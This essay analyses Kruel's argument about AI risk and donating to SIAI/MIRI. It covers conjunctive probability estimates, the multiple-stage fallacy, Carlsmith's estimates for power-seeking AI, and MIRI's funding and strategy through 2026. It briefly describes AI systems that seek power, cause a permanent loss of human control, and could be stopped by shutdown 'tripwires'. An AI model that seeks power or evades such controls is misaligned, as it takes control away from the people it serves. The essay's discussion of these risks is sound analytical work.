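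The premises overlap more than the commenters noticed. If P4 is true, and dangerous self-improvement is the default outcome of creating AGI, then it must also be possible and affordable. So P4 more or less contains P1, P2 and P3, and the formula reduces to P4 and P5.

A commenter pointed out that an intelligence explosion (FOOM) could happen without being the default outcome, and that it could come in a thousand years' time even if people develop AGI slowly. Kruel's conjunction therefore leaves out some futures in which an explosion happens. gwern concluded that it set "a lower bound, at best".

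The probability that all the premises are true is a lower bound on the probability of an outcome if the premises guarantee it but some aren't needed, because the outcome can also happen in other ways. It is an upper bound if every premise is needed but the list is incomplete, because something else could still prevent the outcome. Kruel's list includes premises that aren't needed and omits others that are. He himself wrote that many more premises had to be true, for example that each level of intelligence can handle its own complexity. So the probability of all five premises could be higher or lower than the probability of FOOM. The only firm limit comes from the premises that FOOM requires, so FOOM is no more likely than P3.

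gwern had a further complaint, about splitting. Suppose you hold that nobody should be more than 99% sure of anything. A theory with two parts can then have a probability of at most 0.99², or about 0.98. Now divide each part into three finer claims, cap each of those at 99% too, and the maximum drops to 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. Nothing has changed except the number of lines on the page. To leave the total where it was, each of the finer claims would need a probability of about 0.997, which the rule forbids. gwern had seen someone estimate the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) with no figure above 99%, even for the trip to the hospital.

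Kruel conceded the point about double-counting, saying that he had not intended it and that, as far as his text suggested it, "I am simply wrong". He conceded little else, and told another commenter that most of gwern's remaining criticisms did not apply to what he had written.

### A stray factor of ten

Abram Demski's interview with Kruel shows how easily these calculations go astray. Kruel had asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. Demski described a human-level AI that met five conditions and gave each a rough number:

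- it has long-term goals of its own (0.1)
- nobody has socialised it (0.1)
- it finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9)
- its goal is very bad for humans (0.5)
- it has no equally capable peers (0.1)

He published the product as 0.000045. A reader then noticed that he had multiplied six numbers for five conditions, including an extra 0.1 by mistake. The corrected product is 0.00045. Demski raised this to 0.001 because he had described only one "fairly narrow scenario" and expected other scenarios to add a good deal to the total.

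The numbers also aren't independent. Demski observed that an AI with peers would be more likely to become socialised, so multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 counts part of the same reduction in risk twice. To his credit, he saw the larger problem, which was that he had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them until it was small. He wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them.

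Muehlhauser tried to avoid the long list of premises. Replying to Karnofsky's criticism of SIAI in 2012, he said the case for worrying about AI did not depend on an intelligence explosion. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that people could improve the odds of a good outcome and should start now.

Muehlhauser's argument is as conjunctive as Kruel's, since all of its claims still have to be true. The combination is more probable because each claim is weaker, and "eventually" allows for far more possible futures than "quickly". Muehlhauser changed the question from whether FOOM will happen to whether AI will end badly, which is what a donor should care about.

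### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky named this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

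Yudkowsky found three errors in such estimates. First, people forget to consider how the world must have changed for the earlier stages to succeed. For example, a Trump who had won four stages was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. Second, people overlook other ways to reach the result. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki version of the argument, notes that Trump won enough delegates to make Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention, unnecessary. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely. This is the same as gwern's splitting problem, except that it comes from human caution rather than the 99% rule.

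Yudkowsky went too far in advising against the method entirely. A commenter under *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had called ridiculous, replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that one path really was much more likely than the others. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke predictions into stages all the time.

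Still, it is hard to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded, even for people who know they must. By Kaufman's figures, there was about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. One of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that if it did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be better at reviving people, so most of Kaufman's later estimates would have to change.

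### Six premises for doom, or several for survival

The most careful calculation of this sort is the work of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy. Carlsmith estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

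1. By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

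The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

This list avoids most of Kruel's mistakes. Its first premise combines possibility and affordability, and none of the six requires an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith also called the result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and he added a percentage point or two to allow for that. An appendix compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. Carlsmith admitted that this agreement is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. With more optimistic and more pessimistic inputs, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

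A list like this also needs updating as events unfold. If the first premise is now considered true, the combined probability of the remaining five is about 8%, though those estimates may need to change too.

Nate Soares of MIRI (2022) reversed this structure in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, arguing that survival requires many things to go right. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. People must solve the technical problem of aligning AI, the organisations that build it must handle it safely, and somebody must have a plan for using it to prevent others from destroying the world. He argued that failure at any one of these would be enough for ruin.

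This argument has the same form as Kruel's, applied to the opposite outcome, and is open to the same errors. If survival requires three independent successes, each with a 50% chance, the probability of survival is 12.5%. But an organisation competent enough to align an AI is probably also better than average at handling it, so the true figure would be higher. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of this problem in disjunctive arguments generally.

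In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI is stronger than people, and that nobody could prepare for all of them on the first attempt. The other speaker objects that 24 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only 29% of the time, and that a 90% chance overall would require 99.6% at each step. Image generators learned to paint hands, birds and composition together, though the same reasoning could have "proved" that no program would ever paint well because it would have to master each separately. A commenter replied that the early generators were terrible and improved by trial and error, which is harmless with pictures but may not be with a superintelligence.

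MIRI has also applied the disjunctive argument to the speed of progress, which is closer to Kruel's P1. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), MIRI argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. These advantages make a rapid lead more likely once such an AI exists, but they don't make it more likely that such an AI will exist.

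### A sound version of the calculation

Kruel's aim is still achievable with a better list. Pick a date. Let A mean that by then people have built an AI able to do AI research, B that an explosion from that point is affordable, and E that the explosion happens by the date. Since E cannot happen without A and B,

P(E) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(E|A∧B)

This gives the probability itself rather than a bound. P1, P2 and P3 become part of B. A date replaces the vague "quickly" in P5, and the "default outcome" in P4 becomes the last term, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Evidence about automated research mainly affects the estimate of A, and evidence about diminishing returns mainly affects the estimate of B.

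The inputs would still be guesses, so the answer should be a range, as Carlsmith's was. Kruel also wanted to allow for doubts about the method. In 2011 he wrote that a few persuasive blog posts might lead him to give a particle accelerator a 20% chance of destroying the universe, and that he would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it could be too low as well as too high, because a bad list of premises can omit a route to disaster as easily as it can invent one.

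For a donor, the probability of an explosion is also only part of the calculation:

P(disaster) = P(E) × P(disaster|E) + P(not E) × P(disaster|not E)

The two parts may call for different remedies. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers while worsening others, such as the concentration of power. The second part can also be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion has a 10% chance of happening and would end in disaster half the time, while slower progress would end in disaster 5% of the time. The total risk is then 9.5%, and nearly half of it comes from futures without an explosion, which Kruel's formula leaves out.

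## Premises six to nine: would a donation to the institute do the most good?

For the second half of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel assumed that P1 to P5 are all true. An intelligence explosion is coming, and he asks whether giving money to SIAI is a good response. He again joined the premises in one line:

P(CHARITY) = P(P6∧P7∧P8∧P9)

One commenter thought this calculation was separate enough from P(FOOM) to belong in a different document. Kruel wanted them together to show that even a reader convinced of the danger could doubt that SIAI was the right charity or that this was the time to act.

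### P6: can SIAI solve Friendly AI?

Under P6, Kruel mainly argues that the biggest danger isn't automatically the best one to spend money on. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity, some other danger has a 10% chance, and either would cause the same loss, x. If A is the probability of solving Friendly AI and B the probability of solving the other problem, the expected benefits are 0.6Ax and 0.1Bx, so AI is the better target only if A is more than a sixth of B. Multiplying a 70% risk by a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it gives 0.00007, while a 10% risk with a 10% chance of a solution gives 0.01, over 140 times as much.

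The reasoning is right, but the threshold of one sixth is too high, because humanity has to survive both dangers. If they are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Removing the AI risk raises this to 90%, a gain of 54 points, while removing the other risk raises it only to 40%, a gain of 4 points, since AI may still kill everyone. On these figures, A needs to be only about a thirteenth of B. One commenter went further, arguing that a Friendly AI would also protect people from most other dangers.

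Kruel suspected that A was far smaller than that. Friendly AI contains many subproblems, and he thought an honest estimate had to allow for all of them. For example, an AI that maximises expected utility might be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If nobody could solve that puzzle, the AI's designers would have to rely on a patch based on human intuition.

Two commenters thought P6 was too strict. One said a donation should be judged by how much it raised the chance that anybody would solve the problem. The other pointed out that SIAI might succeed without solving it, by preventing everyone else from building AGI. Kruel accepted that SIAI could make people aware of the risk, but his interviews suggested that many researchers already were, "to the point of being bothered".

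### P7 and P8: could the work backfire?

Under P7, Kruel worried that research on Friendly AI might make ordinary AGI easier to build by solving problems common to both, and that SIAI could not protect its findings from spies or disloyal staff. SIAI's representatives expressed a similar worry in a 2011 interview with Karnofsky, saying that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could work directly against their mission.

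P8 concerns outcomes worse than extinction. Kruel feared an almost-friendly AI, and also that SIAI's staff might use their power selfishly. A commenter argued that good intentions don't guarantee a better outcome, since a faulty Friendly AI might kill people to end their suffering, while an AI with random goals might keep humans in something like a wildlife preserve.

The standard reply was that a donor should care about the net effect. SIAI could speed up dangerous AI a little and still be worth supporting if it did more to make AI safe. The first three premises then fit into one expression for the value of an extra dollar:

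V × (h − k) − W × m

Here h is how much the dollar raises humanity's chance of survival by making AI safer, and k is how much it lowers that chance by bringing dangerous AI closer. V is the value of survival compared with extinction. The variable m is how much the dollar raises the chance of a fate worse than extinction, and W is how much worse that fate would be.

Kruel's P7 and P8 in effect require k and m to be zero. But a donor needs only a total that is positive and larger than other charities offer, so a donation could still be good even if P(CHARITY) were very low. If h is tiny, though, even small values of k and m could cancel it.

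### P9: why now, and why this charity?

P9 is that it makes sense to support SIAI at this time. A commenter objected that this is the argument's conclusion, and that if it is true, the other premises are unnecessary.

Kruel's footnote suggests a narrower meaning. It quotes Karnofsky telling Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and donor to SIAI, that work useful only in the distant future is probably a waste, since somebody will have better tools by then. In the conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it misbehaved. He admitted that tripwires were hard to value without knowing how far off AGI was. P9 would be a reasonable premise if it meant that work done now will still be useful when AGI arrives.

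Another commenter noticed a missing premise. For SIAI to be the best charity, no other charity can do more good with the next dollar, and groups that encourage effective giving might do more. Kruel called this problem "incredibly mathy" and was happy to leave it to people like Karnofsky. So his essay never compares SIAI with another charity, though its conclusion is about the best use of a donation.

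Kruel said that SIAI deserved a share of the world's resources but wouldn't be his only choice. He drew an analogy with GiveWell, which ranked the Against Malaria Foundation first, though that was no reason to ignore children with parasites. The two parts of his position are harder to combine than he suggests. If SIAI was receiving much less than its proper share, an extra dollar there should have done an unusual amount of good. He needed to believe either that SIAI already had enough or that some other cause was even shorter of money.

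### Tiny chances and asteroids

Some supporters thought that even a tiny chance of success was worth paying for because humanity's future was at stake. Karnofsky regarded this as Pascal's mugging. He debated it with the philosopher Nick Beckstead in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010).

Beckstead compared the donation to a vote. In some American swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and people don't usually consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. If someone's efforts had the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, they would save about seven lives on average, counting only people already alive.

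Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him if he trusted them. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no probability he trusted for SIAI's success, and he wasn't comfortable saying it was above any threshold. Beckstead answered that people can be confident a probability is above some minimum without knowing the exact figure. For example, he didn't know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would say at least one in a thousand.

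I think Beckstead's answer works for the danger but not for the charity.

A donor also needs to know that the money is more likely to help than to harm, which requires a maximum for k as well as a minimum for h. Another commenter asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce the risk instead caused the end of life.

SIAI's representatives agreed with Karnofsky on this point. They told him that others might use Pascal's mugging to argue for SIAI, but that they themselves did not. They thought their chance of making a difference was much better than tiny.

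Yvain also argued from a large probability, guessing that unfriendly AI had perhaps a 50% chance of seriously damaging or destroying civilisation within a few centuries if nobody did much to prevent it. If an asteroid had the same chance of hitting Earth, or even a 10% chance, Yvain would be shaking people and asking why they weren't building deflectors.

Kruel agreed that a 50% risk would justify spending a large part of the world's resources. He objected to reaching 50% by making up a conjecture and noting that there was no evidence either way. Astronomers can track an asteroid, but Yvain's guess had no comparable evidence to support it. Still, being unable to measure a danger doesn't make it improbable. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, later decided that extreme uncertainty was a reason to prepare when a risk was plausible and the stakes were this high. Even if the risk is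 real, a donor still has to ask whether the institute can reduce it.

### Did Kruel need to read the Sequences?

Yvain had begun by asking whether Kruel had read all of the Sequences. Kruel said that reading them would take him half a year, and asked whether people without the time had to stay out of the discussion.

Yvain offered two comparisons. A believer who ignores atheists until they have read every theologian is being unfair, but a neurosurgeon can reasonably ignore advice from somebody who has never studied medicine. Yvain wasn't sure which case was closer. The Sequences had changed Yvain's mind about AI, but Yvain looked through the list and couldn't find the posts that had done it.

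Kruel answered with a survey of LessWrong members, in which 38.5% said they had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome threat to humanity's survival. At most 43% of those who had read that much could therefore have ranked it first. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first, as one commenter said he did.

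Karnofsky is a better example for Kruel. In his May 2012 critique on LessWrong, he said he had read the vast majority of the Sequences and disagreed with very little. He still didn't think they showed that their author was unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball don't show that the writer can play. The Sequences might help a donor judge P1 to P5, but to judge P6 to P9 the donor also needs to know what SIAI's researchers have achieved and what they would do with more money.

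### What GiveWell found

GiveWell had been asking this question since 2010. Karnofsky wrote that year that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors.

In the 2011 interview, SIAI's representatives said it spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They had no immediate plans for more money, though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. For a new donor in early 2011, that nearly answered P9 directly. Karnofsky was unsure whether to advise existing donors to continue. He wanted achievements that would impress outsiders, such as patents, successful products or more relevant publications.

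By May 2012 he was harsher. He imagined SIAI switching on an AGI after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that it was friendly, and he still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred "tools" to "agents". A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the user decides what to do.

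Karnofsky thought SIAI was encouraging people to build agents. He wrote that its work would increase the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all, though he thought it far more likely to have no effect. He compared some of the research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also criticised SIAI's management, noting a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds it until they choose a charity.

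Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, accepted many of the complaints about management. He said SIAI had improved its financial controls and won court judgments against two former employees. He also thought reforming SIAI would be easier than starting again, since it already had donors and experience. Yudkowsky replied that making a tool safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

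Karnofsky answered that SIAI had to be more impressive if its mission was as broad as these replies implied, because donors had fewer specific results to hold it to. But Muehlhauser was right about the incentives to build agents, which AI companies now build because customers want work done.

### P6 on the record

After changing its name in 2013, MIRI concentrated on technical research. That October, thirteen years after its founding, the institute was still writing down the problems it needed to solve. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

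The most thorough outside test came in 2016, when Beckstead led an investigation of MIRI for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky was then running. MIRI chose five recent results for review, mostly about how an ideal reasoner should handle mathematical statements it can't yet check. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

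The reviewers were not impressed, except by one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. That may be true, but a donor still has little evidence for judging the work.

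Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and valued having researchers with an unusual approach. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on how to give an AI the right goals, a problem MIRI had discussed in depth since 2001.

Larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, after an outstanding machine-learning researcher strongly praised one of MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the funder now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) added about $2.65 million. The last and largest of these grants, about $7.7 million, covered much of MIRI's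 budget for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020).

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for these grants are closer to Beckstead's argument from 2010 than to a refutation of Kruel, though supporters could take the grants as one. It funded a modest chance of a large benefit as one part of a much larger programme, and Kruel had said he would do the same with the world's resources.

Nate Soares (2020) wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It aimed to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without the training methods behind today's neural networks. By 2024, MIRI had also lost confidence in the rest of the field. Malo Bourgon (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

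MIRI hasn't solved Friendly AI and no longer expects to. But in 2012 a commenter said it might succeed by stopping others from building AGI, and that became its strategy. MIRI (2025) says its main work is now to warn the public and help governments agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025, and MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement. MIRI reports that members of Congress found the book valuable, but says it doesn't yet know how much action will follow.

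### P7 on the record

Kruel feared that SIAI's discoveries would help people build AGI. The institute seems to have had more influence by making AGI look important and achievable than through its discoveries. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, who became an early investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

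Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics, and nobody knows whether or when these companies would have appeared otherwise. Still, his account makes P7 hard to believe as Kruel wrote it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried about a different kind of harm, because it believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety or afraid to be associated with it.

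There were also benefits. Open Philanthropy says its conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to work on AI risk, and Tallinn later co-founded two other organisations concerned with such risks. The institute may therefore have helped to create both the companies racing to build AGI and much of the opposition to the race. Whether the net effect was good depends mostly on how the race ends. P8 is even harder to test, because nobody has built the almost-friendly superintelligence that Kruel described.

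### P9 in 2026

The case for giving at a particular time has changed with MIRI's finances. In 2011 a donation of $5,000 would have covered about 1% of SIAI's annual spending. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. The $3.4 million total was a record for MIRI but well short of the target. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts would pay for about two years of spending at the planned rate, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

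MIRI could still use a small donation because it wants to hire more people and try new projects, but it needs one less urgently than it did in December 2025. Donors also have to judge a different kind of work. Book sales and meetings with politicians are easier to count than progress on Friendly AI, but neither count measures how much the risk has fallen. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had been successes, how MIRI could tell, and what they showed about the team's ability to carry out new ones. Karnofsky asked for similar evidence in 2011.
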